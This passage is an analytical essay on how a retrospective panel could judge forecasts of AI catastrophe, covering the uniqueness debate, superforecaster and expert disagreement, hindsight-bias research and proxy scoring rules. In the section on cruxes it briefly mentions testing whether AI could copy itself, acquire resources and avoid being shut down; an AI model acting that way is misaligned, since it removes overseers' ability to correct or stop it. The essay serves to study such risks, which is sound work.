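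More recent permissivists don't accept every consistent opinion. Thomas Kelly, in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013), argues that uniqueness is hard to believe when opinions come in fine degrees. If two well-informed people study the same file and settle on 70% and 71%, uniqueness implies that at least one of them is unreasonable, which seems too harsh.

A defender of uniqueness can answer that the evidence supports a range, say 65% to 75%, and that the only reasonable response is to have no opinion more exact than that. This answer keeps the claim that only one response is reasonable, but gives up the claim that the evidence supports a single probability.

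Miriam Schoenfield answers White's pill argument in *Permission to Believe* (2014). She argues that reasonable people can have different standards for moving from evidence to opinion. One juror may put more weight on simple explanations and another on how similar cases turned out. Each thinks her own standards are more likely to lead to the truth, so she has good reason to weigh the evidence by them rather than take a pill that might give her the other juror's conclusion.

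I find this convincing for the juror but less so for a panel. The juror can rely on her own standards because they are hers. A panel that accepts Schoenfield's view has to decide which standards are reasonable before it can say whether *any* of them would lead from the evidence of 2027 to 2%. White's argument is also much stronger against permitting opposite verdicts than against permitting both 70% and 71%. Ana and Ben's disagreement falls between these cases, since they agree that a catastrophe is unlikely but their probabilities differ by a factor of ten.

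### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

The XPT gives some idea of how much informed people disagree about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 6% and 1%. Participants debated for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

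Some of the difference between such numbers may come from the format of the question rather than the evidence. In a related survey of the public, people gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, than when asked for a percentage. One commenter on the announcement put the difference at six orders of magnitude. An institute staff member replied that the effect had surprised the researchers, but was probably smaller for tournament participants, who knew the subject or were used to working with probabilities. A panel could have the same problem, and might ask its members in both formats.

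The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

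The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's case well. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he saw no evidence that the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours when they hadn't after 50 to 100.

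The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the groups expected one of their top cruxes to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

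Bayes' theorem helps explain why shared evidence can do so little to reduce disagreement. A probability $p$ can be written as odds, $p/(1-p)$. New evidence multiplies a person's odds by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The sceptics' final 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012, and the concerned group's 20% is odds of 0.25, roughly 200 times higher. If both groups see the same evidence and agree about how strong it is, both sets of odds change by the same factor, so the concerned group's odds remain roughly 200 times higher.

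According to Karger, the sceptics thought the METR finding had about a 1% chance of occurring, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, roughly a tenfold increase in odds. If the concerned group raised its odds by the same factor, its estimate would go from 20% to 71%. The groups would then be further apart in percentage points, even though neither had misread the evidence. Bringing both above 90% would take evidence about 10,000 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

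Much depends on people's starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group assumed that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. These differences look a lot like Schoenfield's different standards.

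A defender of uniqueness doesn't have to accept that both are reasonable. People can disagree for a long time because one side is wrong and won't admit it. The institute also chose these participants because they disagreed, so their disagreement exaggerates how divided informed people are. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so some participants may have been following them.

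The two groups' views were also closer than their headline forecasts. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned gave 40%. Much of the dispute was about timing. The median date by which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. A panel might make more progress by ruling on such parts of the question than on the overall probability.

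### What a panel could announce

A panel can always produce a single number by averaging. For Challenger, treating every value of $s$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives about a 21% chance of a joint failure. But a panel with more confidence in the backup rings would get a lower number from the same data. Reporting only the 21% would hide that it depends on a choice the panel couldn't settle from the data.

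Giving a range is more candid, but a range can mean three things, and the panel should say which it means. It may think that there was one right number but be unable to locate it more exactly. It may think, as Keynes might have, that the evidence was too thin to support any exact number. Or it may think that every number in the range was reasonable. Suppose the ruling on Ana and Ben's question is 5% to 20%. If the panel means that every number in that range was reasonable, nobody can criticize Ben's 20%, but if it means that only one was right, Ben's forecast may have been four times the right number.

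Whether a range of probabilities is useful depends on the decision. Draper points out that allowing for more uncertainty about the O-rings only strengthened the case against launching, because more of the range lay above any risk that NASA could have accepted. With AI, the range can extend both above and below the risk that would justify acting. For example, the government considering a safeguard might find it worth buying only if the risk is above 5%. It couldn't tell whether it should have bought the safeguard from a ruling that any estimate from 0.12% to 20% was reasonable.

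A panel could also limit itself to saying which forecasts were unreasonable. Feynman did this without knowing the true probability of failure. Managers knew that hot gas had eroded the O-rings on earlier shuttle flights. Because the erosion was only a third as deep as the erosion that made a ring fail in a test, they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The managers' confidence was therefore unjustified whether the true risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10.

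This kind of verdict would be harder to reach on AI, where careful people hold views near both ends of the range. To call 0.12% unreasonable, a panel would have to find an error in the sceptics' reasoning as plain as the one Feynman found, and in eight weeks of argument, well-prepared opponents didn't find one that the sceptics accepted. The same is true of the concerned group's 20%. A panel could still reject a forecast of one in a billion, or of 99%, but it would not reject Ana's or Ben's.

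If even that seems too much, the panel can decline to rule. Then Ana and Ben get no score, and the one who did better work gets no credit. A better option may be to publish a conditional ruling, as the Challenger review did when it left $s$ in its formula. The panel could rule that the evidence available in 2027 supported one probability for someone who expected the world to change slowly, and a higher one for someone who took the extinction of less intelligent species as a guide. If Ana and Ben had written down their starting assumptions in 2027, the panel could check whether 2% and 20% followed from them.

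## Whether judges who know the outcome can set it aside

In 2041 the members of a retrospective panel will know whether an AI system has caused a million deaths, and they will have to judge what the evidence of 2027 supported without using that knowledge. Since the 1970s, psychologists have been testing whether people can do this. People generally can't do it completely, but the size of the error varies a lot, and some of what looks like error may be reasonable learning from the outcome.

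### The same evidence, before and after

In 1975 Fischhoff gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Students who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Students who had read of a different outcome also gave that outcome a higher probability than the uninformed students did.

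To test whether the students who knew the ending used it only because they thought they were supposed to, Fischhoff asked people who knew an outcome to guess what probability others would give without knowing it. Baron and Hershey explain that these guesses were still higher than the probabilities those other people gave. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the account seemed relevant. This could be a serious problem for a panel with a large file of documents from 2027, because after a catastrophe the documents that warned of it will look like the important ones.

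Kamin and Rachlinski tested the effect on a decision about risk. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge. If ice or a loose boat jammed under the bridge in winter, the river could flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. By the Hand formula, the operator was worth hiring if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%. In the recording, one dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector claimed four or five had in 40 years but couldn't recall any of the occasions.

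A third of the students heard this as a planning meeting, before anything had happened. The rest heard it as a trial, after a flood in the bridge's first winter had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision. At the planning meeting, six of the 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of the 51 (57%) found the city at fault for not hiring one. About half of the trial group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to think of ways that events could have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference. Of those who heard it, 56% found the city at fault, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

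The students also estimated the probability of a flood. From the averages that Kamin and Rachlinski give for each side, the planning group's overall average works out at about 9% and the trial group's at about 13%. That is a fairly small shift, but it crossed the 10% threshold. A panel that only has to say whether a risk was above some threshold could therefore reach the wrong verdict in a close case, although its estimate of the risk is only a few points too high. (The students may have decided who should win and then picked a number to match. Those who sided with the city gave about 7% in both groups.)

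These were students deciding alone, whereas a panel would discuss the case. Discussion may not help much, because when real jurors deliberate, the side with a majority on the first ballot usually wins. A bias that changes which side has the majority will therefore probably also change the verdict.

### Blame when everyone knows the odds

Baron and Hershey tested whether outcomes affect how people judge a decision even when they don't get the probability wrong. In the first of their five studies, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all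 the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should take the outcome into account. Seven said they shouldn't, and the eighth was unsure. Four believed they had ignored it, but all four had rated the successes higher.

The second study, with 41 students, tested one possible explanation, that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. The students' ratings of the arguments shifted this way when a physician had chosen the surgery but not when the patient had, so this can't be the whole explanation.

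The third study used gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decider had extra information. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, their rating depended on how the gamble would have turned out, averaging 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

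In the fourth study, 29 students predicted how competent each physician would be in the future, knowing that somebody else performed the operations. Baron and Hershey excluded the students who thought the outcome was relevant, and the rest still rated physicians 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale after a success. One student who defended using outcomes said a good result shows that the physician has good luck with decisions.

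In the last study, Baron asked 111 students in his decision-making class to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. The classmate drew first from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, because that suggested the mystery deck had plenty more, and right if it was black. Yet the students trusted the classmate more after the mistake. Among those whose willingness to let the classmate choose again had changed, 13 out of 14 became more willing after two wins, and 12 out of 15 became less willing after two losses.

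The samples were small, but the main result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Among the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, it was still 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 1.1.

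Most of the others thought that outcomes *should* count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale. So some outcome bias may come from people's beliefs about what makes a decision good. A panel could choose members who accept the distinction between a decision and its result, but accepting it isn't enough to stop the outcome from affecting their ratings.

Jaeger's experiments give another reason for a panel to announce a probability and let a formula assign praise and blame. In one experiment, 214 people judged a farmer whose cheap farming method caused a landslide that destroyed a neighbour's barn. Jaeger varied the cost of a safer method ($6 or $100,000), the chance of a landslide (0.2% or 20%) and the value of the barn ($4,000 or $400,000). Raising the probability a hundredfold raised the average negligence rating from 4.7 to 5.6 on an eight-point scale. Raising the value of the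 barn a hundredfold had no measurable effect, although people said afterwards that all three facts had influenced them about equally. When the safer method cost $100,000 and there was a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, 44% thought the farmer negligent for not using it.

Jaeger told participants the probability, and every case ended in harm, so the experiment doesn't measure hindsight bias. But it suggests that if hindsight raised a jury's estimate of the risk, the higher estimate would count against the defendant more than the arithmetic justifies. It also suggests that asking a panel whether a forecaster was reasonable is a poor way to find out what probability the panel has in mind, since a hundredfold difference in risk changed participants' answers by only one point out of eight.

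### Doctors, judges and clear cases

Experts show hindsight bias too. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes a study in which physicians and medical students read about four patients and ranked five possible diagnoses. Some of them knew the correct diagnosis, and the researchers asked them to rank the five as they would have without knowing it. Half of this group ranked the correct diagnosis first, compared with 30% of those who didn't know it. In another study, anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. Their judgments that the care was appropriate fell by 31% when they read that the patient's injury was permanent instead of temporary.

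Results for judges are mixed. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, reports that federal magistrate judges who knew how an appeal had ended overestimated how likely they would have been to predict it. But in a study of 900 state and federal judges, those who knew what a police search had turned up were just as likely to rule that police had good grounds for it as those who didn't. Judges also did better than the public in a case about a railway that kept running trains on a track that had been declared hazardous. The table gives the share of people who would have sided against the railway, the therapist or the city in three of these experiments.

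| Case and judges | Outcome unknown | Harm known |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge operator, students | 24% | 57% |
| Hazardous track, mock jurors | 33% | 67% |
| Hazardous track, judges | 15% | 25% |
| Therapist with a dangerous patient, mock jurors | 9% | 24% |

The judges' increase was small enough to be due to chance, though an increase of the same size might not be in a larger sample. Judges also rule on searches all the time. A panel of AI experts would have no comparable experience judging AI catastrophes, so it may do no better than the physicians.

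Two large reviews found a smaller average effect than these cases might suggest. A 1991 review of 122 studies found a small effect, and a 2004 review of 95 studies found a small to medium one. But the 1991 review also estimated that, on an unfamiliar task where the event did happen, at most 7% to 27% of people might make a different decision because of hindsight. That is enough to reverse a close vote but rarely a clear one. In the therapist's case, most people still found no negligence even when the patient had become violent.

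The bias also depends on whether people can explain the outcome. In one experiment that *Hindsight Evidence* cites, it didn't appear when the outcome was due to chance events that nobody could have foreseen. In another, it disappeared when the researchers made it hard to see what had caused the outcome. It was also absent when people could easily calculate the probability. These exceptions are unlikely to help a panel that meets after an AI catastrophe. Nobody could calculate the probability in 2027, and by 2041 investigators will probably have published a detailed account of what caused the disaster and who ignored the warnings.

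The panel may find it easier to set the outcome aside if there is no catastrophe. In the therapist experiment, 9% of people found negligence when they read nothing about what the patient did next, 6% when they read that he had harmed nobody, and 24% when they read about the violence. The numbers are too small to settle much, but knowing that nothing happened seems to have had less effect than knowing about the violence.

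### When the outcome is good evidence

Even people who reason perfectly should react more to an event than to a non-event, so some of what is called "hindsight bias" may not be a bias. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts are too quick to treat outcomes as irrelevant. Bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision.

The essay's main example is *Sherrod v. Berry*, an American case about a police officer who shot a driver during an attempted arrest. The officer said that the driver had reached quickly into his coat, as if for a weapon. The driver was unarmed, but most of the appeal judges thought the jury shouldn't hear this, because the officer hadn't known it when he fired. The dissenters replied that this evidence could help the jury work out how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. The dissenters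 seem right, because a man without a gun is less likely to have moved as if he were drawing one. The jury would still judge the officer on what he saw, and would use the outcome only as evidence of what he saw.

If a father bets half of his children's savings on black at roulette, everyone knows that his chance of losing is 52.6%. Because the risk is already known, a court can't learn anything about how prudent the bet was from whether he won.

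A panel judging Ana and Ben could be in either position. Suppose Ben says that in 2027 he saw worrying test results from an AI company, which has since destroyed them. A catastrophe would make his story more believable, so it could properly change the panel's view of what evidence he had. Baron and Hershey noted in 1988 that outcomes are especially useful when the decider has a reason to hide what he knew, and in a 1992 paper they returned to the question of when judging by outcomes is justified. But if the panel has all the evidence Ben had and knows what probability it supported, the catastrophe can't change that probability.

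The difficult case is a panel that has the whole file but isn't sure how to read it. Suppose its members think the evidence is equally likely to have supported a probability of 1% or 10%, which gives an average of 5.5%. Suppose also that the justified probability is calibrated.

If the event happens, it favours 10% over 1% by ten to one. The panel should now be 91% confident that the evidence supported 10%, and its average rises to

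$$0.91\times10\%+0.09\times1\%\approx9.2\%.$$

If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is $0.90/0.99$, or about 0.91 to 1. The panel's confidence in the 10% estimate falls only from 50% to 48%, and its average estimate falls from 5.5% to 5.3%. The average should therefore move about 17 times as far if the event happens as it does if the event doesn't happen.

The same reasoning works for any spread of opinion. If the panel's average is $m$ and its uncertainty has a standard deviation of $s$, an event multiplies the weight on each possible probability by that probability. The new average is

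$$\frac{m^2+s^2}{m}=m+\frac{s^2}{m},$$

and after a non-event it is $m-s^2/(1-m)$. A panel that is certain of its number has an $s$ of zero and shouldn't move at all. The more unsure it is about a small risk, the more it should learn if the event happens.

In the drawbridge case, suppose a student at the planning meeting thinks the annual risk of a flood is about 9%, give or take 6 percentage points. After a flood in the first winter, that student should raise the estimate to about 13%, the trial group's average estimate. So the shift that Kamin and Rachlinski found is no larger than we would expect from people who were quite unsure how risky the bridge was and reasoned perfectly.

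The students may still have been biased. We don't know how unsure they were, and the judge had told them to give the probability as it stood when the city decided. Fischhoff's second group had even less excuse, because they only had to guess what uninformed people would say. But a gap between foresight and hindsight estimates isn't enough to prove that people reasoned badly.

Peters adds that researchers hadn't checked which estimates were closer to the truth. People may underestimate dangers they have never seen, in which case the trial group may have judged the flood risk more accurately. Kamin and Rachlinski call this possibility a foresight bias. If most people in 2027 were too complacent, the panel could give a much higher probability than they did and still be right.

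*Hindsight Evidence* points out, however, that an outcome counts against a forecaster only if it suggests that the forecast was wrong, and the forecast's being wrong suggests that the forecaster reasoned badly. The second condition often fails with new technologies. If investigators trace the catastrophe to a flaw that nobody could have detected in 2027, the panel has little reason to think it misread the evidence available then. More generally, the outcome should add less when the panel's other evidence is better.

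A panel that learns from the outcome also brings back some of the luck it was meant to remove. In the example, Ben's 20% would look better against a ruling of 9.2% than against one of 5.5%, and the rulings differ only because the higher one takes the outcome into account. This may be worth accepting, since the event is evidence about how to read the file. But the panel should show its calculation. It could write down how unsure it was about the file, work out how far the outcome should move its estimate, and publish the averages from before and after. If its members thought the evidence supported either 1% or 10%, the outcome alone could never justify a ruling above 10%.

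### Making the bias smaller

To do that sum, the panel has to know what it thought before it learned the outcome, and once it has learned the outcome, it's too late to ask. Trying harder doesn't seem to help. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies in which warning people about hindsight bias, urging them to make an effort and paying them for unbiased answers all failed.

Imagining other outcomes works better, provided people actually have to do it. In the successful studies, people had to write down how things could have gone differently or estimate how likely each alternative had been. The judge in the drawbridge trial only asked the students to think about other outcomes, which may be why the instruction failed. Lawyers can sometimes do this for a jury. *Hindsight Evidence* describes a mock trial about a company board in which 29% of people who didn't know the outcome found negligence,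 compared with 57% of those who did. The second figure fell to 37% when the defence lawyer warned people against second-guessing the board. But asking people for too many alternatives can backfire, apparently because they find the task difficult and conclude that the actual outcome must have been likely.

Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, compared three remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 people. One case concerned a farmer who spent her flood-protection money on new kitchens for her workers. In some versions the river stayed low, and in others it flooded and killed three people. Participants who read that it flooded thought a flood had been more likely, and they blamed the farmer more. Estimating the risk before learning the outcome helped somewhat, as did considering how else things might have gone. The most effective remedy was having an expert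 tell them what the probability had been.

A panel can't use that last remedy, because the probability is what it has to find. It could use the first one if someone appointed its members in 2027 and had them record their estimates then, along with how unsure they were. They could revise their estimates in 2041, but they'd have to explain why. This wouldn't help with evidence that was secret in 2027, and some members would have died or lost interest by 2041.

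Kneer and Skoczen also found that outcomes had much less effect when people saw the harmful and harmless versions side by side. A panel could do something similar by judging several past risks together, some that ended badly and some that didn't. If it consistently gave the disasters higher probabilities than the files seemed to justify, its members might notice.

Another approach is to hide the outcome. Some courts split trials in two, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was at fault before they hear how bad the damage was. But those jurors still know an accident happened, and nobody could hide a million deaths from a panel.

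### Judges that can't know what happened

A language model might be able to judge a forecast without being influenced by the outcome, which a human panel can't do. Models are trained on text collected up to a certain date, called the *knowledge cutoff*. A model trained only on text from before 2028, and never updated, would have no information about the outcome. In 2041 a panel could give it the evidence file from 2027 and ask what probability the file supported. The panel could also ask the question in many different ways to see whether the answer was stable, and check the model's calibration on thousands of ordinary questions from 2028 and 2029.

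Such a judge could be quite good, at least on ordinary questions. The Metaculus comparison showed that by the summer of 2026, a team of the best AI bots was forecasting about as well as a team of professionals. Nobody yet knew the answers to its questions, so the bots could not look them up.

Keeping the answers out is much harder when researchers test a model on past events. In a 2025 paper on the pitfalls of such tests, Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe several ways later information can leak in. A model's training data may cover events after its official cutoff. If the model can search the web, a filter for old pages may let through one that somebody has since updated, and the search engine may rank pages by what later turned out to matter. High accuracy on past questions can therefore come from leaked answers instead of good forecasting.

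Even the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose that in 2035 researchers test a model on questions that have already resolved, including Ana and Ben's. The deadline for that question is still five years away, so it can have resolved only if the catastrophe happened. A model could infer this and answer 100% without using any information about AI.

Telling an up-to-date model to pretend that it's 2027 is a poor substitute for a real cutoff. The outcome would still be in its training data and could affect its answer in ways that are hard to detect, much as knowing about the flood affected students who meant to follow the judge's instructions. Also, if people who know about the catastrophe choose the documents for the file, they'll probably pick the ones that now look relevant, and the file will be full of warnings. It would be safer to give the model everything available on the subject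 up to the end of 2027, or to have somebody assemble the file before the outcome is known.

Even with no leaks, a model's answer may not be the justified probability. The model learned from what people wrote before 2028, and if they systematically underestimated how fast AI would improve, it may do the same. A model from 2027 could also have answered the question in 2027, so it seems more like a third forecaster alongside Ana and Ben than a judge. But in 2041 it can read documents that were secret at the time, still without knowing the outcome.

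The model may be most useful as a check on the human panel. Suppose its estimate from the full file is 8%, and the panel, ruling after a catastrophe, decides on 30%. The panel might have a good reason, such as an argument from 2027 that the model underweighted. But it would have to state that reason, and people outside the panel could judge whether it would have persuaded anyone before the catastrophe.

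## Scoring a forecast against a ruled probability

Suppose the panel of 2041 rules that the justified probability was 10%. Ana's forecast of 2% was 8 percentage points too low and Ben's forecast of 20% was 10 points too high, so Ana was closer by difference. But Ben was closer by ratio, since he was off by a factor of two and Ana by a factor of five, so which of them did better depends on the scoring rule.

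The rules for scoring outcomes need only one change, which is to put the ruling where the outcome used to go. For a forecast $p$ and a ruling $r$, the quadratic score is $(p-r)^2$ and the logarithmic score is

$$-\left[r\ln p+(1-r)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

The second formula gives the average log score that the forecaster would earn if events of this kind happened with probability $r$. The minus sign makes lower scores better on both rules. With a ruling of 10%, the two rules disagree, just as they did about events that happen one time in ten. Ana wins on the quadratic score, by 0.0064 to 0.0100, and Ben wins on the logarithmic one, by 0.36 to 0.41. On the quadratic score the lead changes hands at 11%, halfway between the two forecasts. On the logarithmic score they tie when

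$$r\ln\frac{0.20}{0.02}=(1-r)\ln\frac{0.98}{0.80},$$

which gives a ruling of about 8%. Ana wins on both scores if the ruling is below 8%, and Ben wins on both if it is above 11%. In between, whoever picked the scoring rule has picked the winner. A panel that announces a range has a similar problem. If it rules 5% to 15%, Ana is closer to one end and Ben to the other, and the panel hasn't said which of them did better.

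The expected Brier score depends on the squared error. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) notes that the expected log score depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is more sensitive to ratios. This matters most for rare events. Suppose the ruled probability is 1%, and one forecaster said 2% and another said 0.01%. The Brier score puts them almost level, with the second very slightly ahead. Under the log score, after subtracting what a forecast of 1% would get, the second forecaster's penalty is about twelve times the first's. A sponsor who cares whether a risk is 1% or 0.01% should therefore use the log score.

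The quadratic score also has two versions, the squared distance between the two forecasts and the *expected Brier score*. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) gives the example of a student who thinks he has a 15% chance of finishing his dissertation by the end of 2022, while a crowd of experts says 25%. On Brier's 0-to-2 scale, the squared distance is 0.02. The expected Brier score is 0.395, the average of his scores for finishing on time and finishing late, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. The extra 0.375 is the luck term from the Brier identity, and it depends only on the crowd's number. Two people who answer the same questions therefore rank the same on both versions. If they answer different questions, the expected Brier score makes the person with the more uncertain questions look worse.

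### What it pays to report

A forecaster doesn't know in advance what the panel will rule. Suppose she expects its ruling to be $m$ on average. If she reports $p$, her expected quadratic penalty is $(p-m)^2$ plus the variance of the ruling, which she can't affect, so she does best to report $m$. The same is true under the logarithmic score. Her best report therefore matches her own belief only if she expects the panel to be unbiased.

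Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) proved in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that a quadratic score computed against a proxy, meaning any stand-in for the outcome, is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased. A proxy is unbiased if it averages $\theta$ whenever the true probability is $\theta$.

An unbiased panel can still be wrong on every question. If the justified probability is 10%, and the panel is equally likely to rule 5% or 15%, a forecaster who believes 10% should still say 10%. The outcome is also an unbiased proxy, since it is 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Ordinary outcome scoring is therefore a special case of proxy scoring that uses the noisiest possible unbiased proxy.

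To take advantage of a biased proxy, a forecaster has to know which way it is biased. Witkowski and colleagues think few forecasters would know this when the proxy is a crowd's combined forecast. The direction of bias would be easier to know for a panel on AI risk, because its members would probably have published their views.

### How much bias is worth accepting

No panel will be perfectly unbiased, but a slightly biased panel's rulings may still be a better basis for comparing forecasters than outcomes are, because luck affects the rulings less.

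Holzmann and Klar (2021) show in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* how much a less noisy proxy can help. They study forecasts of volatility, meaning how much a price swings. Nobody can observe a day's volatility directly, but the square of that day's return is an unbiased estimate of it. In a simulation with 1,000 daily forecasts, they compared a forecaster who used the correct type of model with three who used cruder ones. When they scored the forecasts against squared daily returns, the forecaster with the correct type of model led the others by only about one standard error, which could easily be luck. When they scored the same forecasts against the sum of squared five-minute returns over the day, which is also unbiased but much less noisy, the lead grew to between 3.5 and 4 standard errors.

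They also proved more generally that replacing the outcome with an unbiased proxy doesn't change the expected gap between two forecasters' scores, and that if the proxy varies less than the outcome, the gap varies less too. Five-minute returns are unbiased because of how prices add up over a day, but a panel isn't guaranteed to be.

We can work out how much bias in the rulings is tolerable. Suppose $n$ similar questions each have a justified probability of $q$, and the events happen at that rate. If Ana and Ben each repeat one forecast on every question, the gap between their average quadratic scores depends only on the average ruling when we score against rulings, and only on the average outcome when we score against outcomes. Whichever average is closer to $q$ gives the fairer comparison.

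Let the panel's rulings all have the same bias $b$, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of $s$. The expected squared error of the average ruling is

$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{n},$$

and the expected squared error of the average outcome is

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{n}.$$

More questions reduce the noise and the luck but not the bias. The table shows the square roots of these errors when $q$ is 10% and the panel's bias and noise are both 5 percentage points.

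| Questions | Panel's typical error | Outcomes' typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 30.0 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 9.5 points |
| 35 | 5.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5.0 points | 0.9 points |

Outcomes are more accurate only beyond 35 questions, and rarer events require more. If the bias and noise are again half of $q$, outcomes need about 395 questions to become as accurate as the panel when $q$ is 1%, and about 4,000 when $q$ is 0.1%. In all of these cases, we would expect roughly four events by then. A panel that is wrong by half is therefore a better guide than a record with fewer than about four events.

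A worse panel loses its advantage over outcomes after far fewer questions. If it rules 10% when 1% was justified, scoring against outcomes is more accurate from the second question onwards.

If the questions are correlated, as questions about AI tend to be, scoring against outcomes may never match scoring against the panel in the table, however many questions are asked. At a correlation of 0.05, the outcomes give no more information than 20 independent questions would, which is too little to beat the panel, assuming its noise is no more correlated than that.

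A panel's bias also doesn't always change who wins. Suppose the justified probability is 10%, so Ana should win on the quadratic score. If the panel rules 5%, it is badly wrong, but Ana still gets the better score. If it rules 15%, Ben gets the better score every time, and asking more questions won't change that.

### Tests on forecasts that people had already made

Nobody seems to have tested scores from a retrospective panel, but researchers have tested scores based on a crowd's forecast. Witkowski and colleagues used 98 questions and 426 forecasters from the third year of the Good Judgment Project. Their proxy was the crowd's average forecast $\bar y$, moved further from 50% by the formula

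$$\frac{\bar y^2}{\bar y^2+(1-\bar y)^2}.$$

The adjustment raises an average of 70% to 84% because each forecaster has only part of the information. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that does so 20% of the time. Two people each flip it once in private and see heads, so each correctly gives a 68% chance of heads on the next flip. Someone who knew about both flips would say 76%. But if both people had watched the same flip, 68% would be right and the adjustment would be a mistake.

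The adjustment could go badly wrong on AI catastrophe. The average of Ana's 2% and Ben's 20% is 11%, which the formula turns into 1.5%, lower than either forecast. Ana and Ben have probably read many of the same reports, so there is little reason to think the truth is more extreme than both their forecasts.

Witkowski and colleagues took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they used the outcomes of 30 questions to decide who was better, then checked whether the same person scored better on up to 30 others. They corrected for the chance that the first 30 outcomes favoured the wrong forecaster. With 30 questions, they estimate that proxy scores identify the better forecaster 73% of the time and outcome scores 82% of the time. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better. We would expect this pattern if proxy scores are less affected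 by luck but somewhat biased, though outcome scores caught up after far fewer questions than in the 35-question example.

Other tests had fairly similar results. Himmelstein and colleagues had people repeatedly forecast events such as the 2020 US presidential election and the price of Bitcoin. Among the 175 people who took part in all five rounds, average scores against the crowd correlated at 0.66 with average Brier scores. The crowd-based scores were better at identifying poor forecasters than at separating good ones from very good ones. Wang and colleagues used several kinds of peer-based score, including proxy scores, to choose the top forecasters in 14 datasets. Combining only those people's forecasts gave more accurate predictions than four standard ways of combining everyone's.

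AI forecasters can be scored in the same way. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* (Hege and Kutyniok, 2026) scored each language model against the combined forecasts of other models. These scores predicted the models' future performance almost as well as Brier scores did and varied much less over time. But the method of combining forecasts mattered a lot, and simple means and medians could perform poorly.

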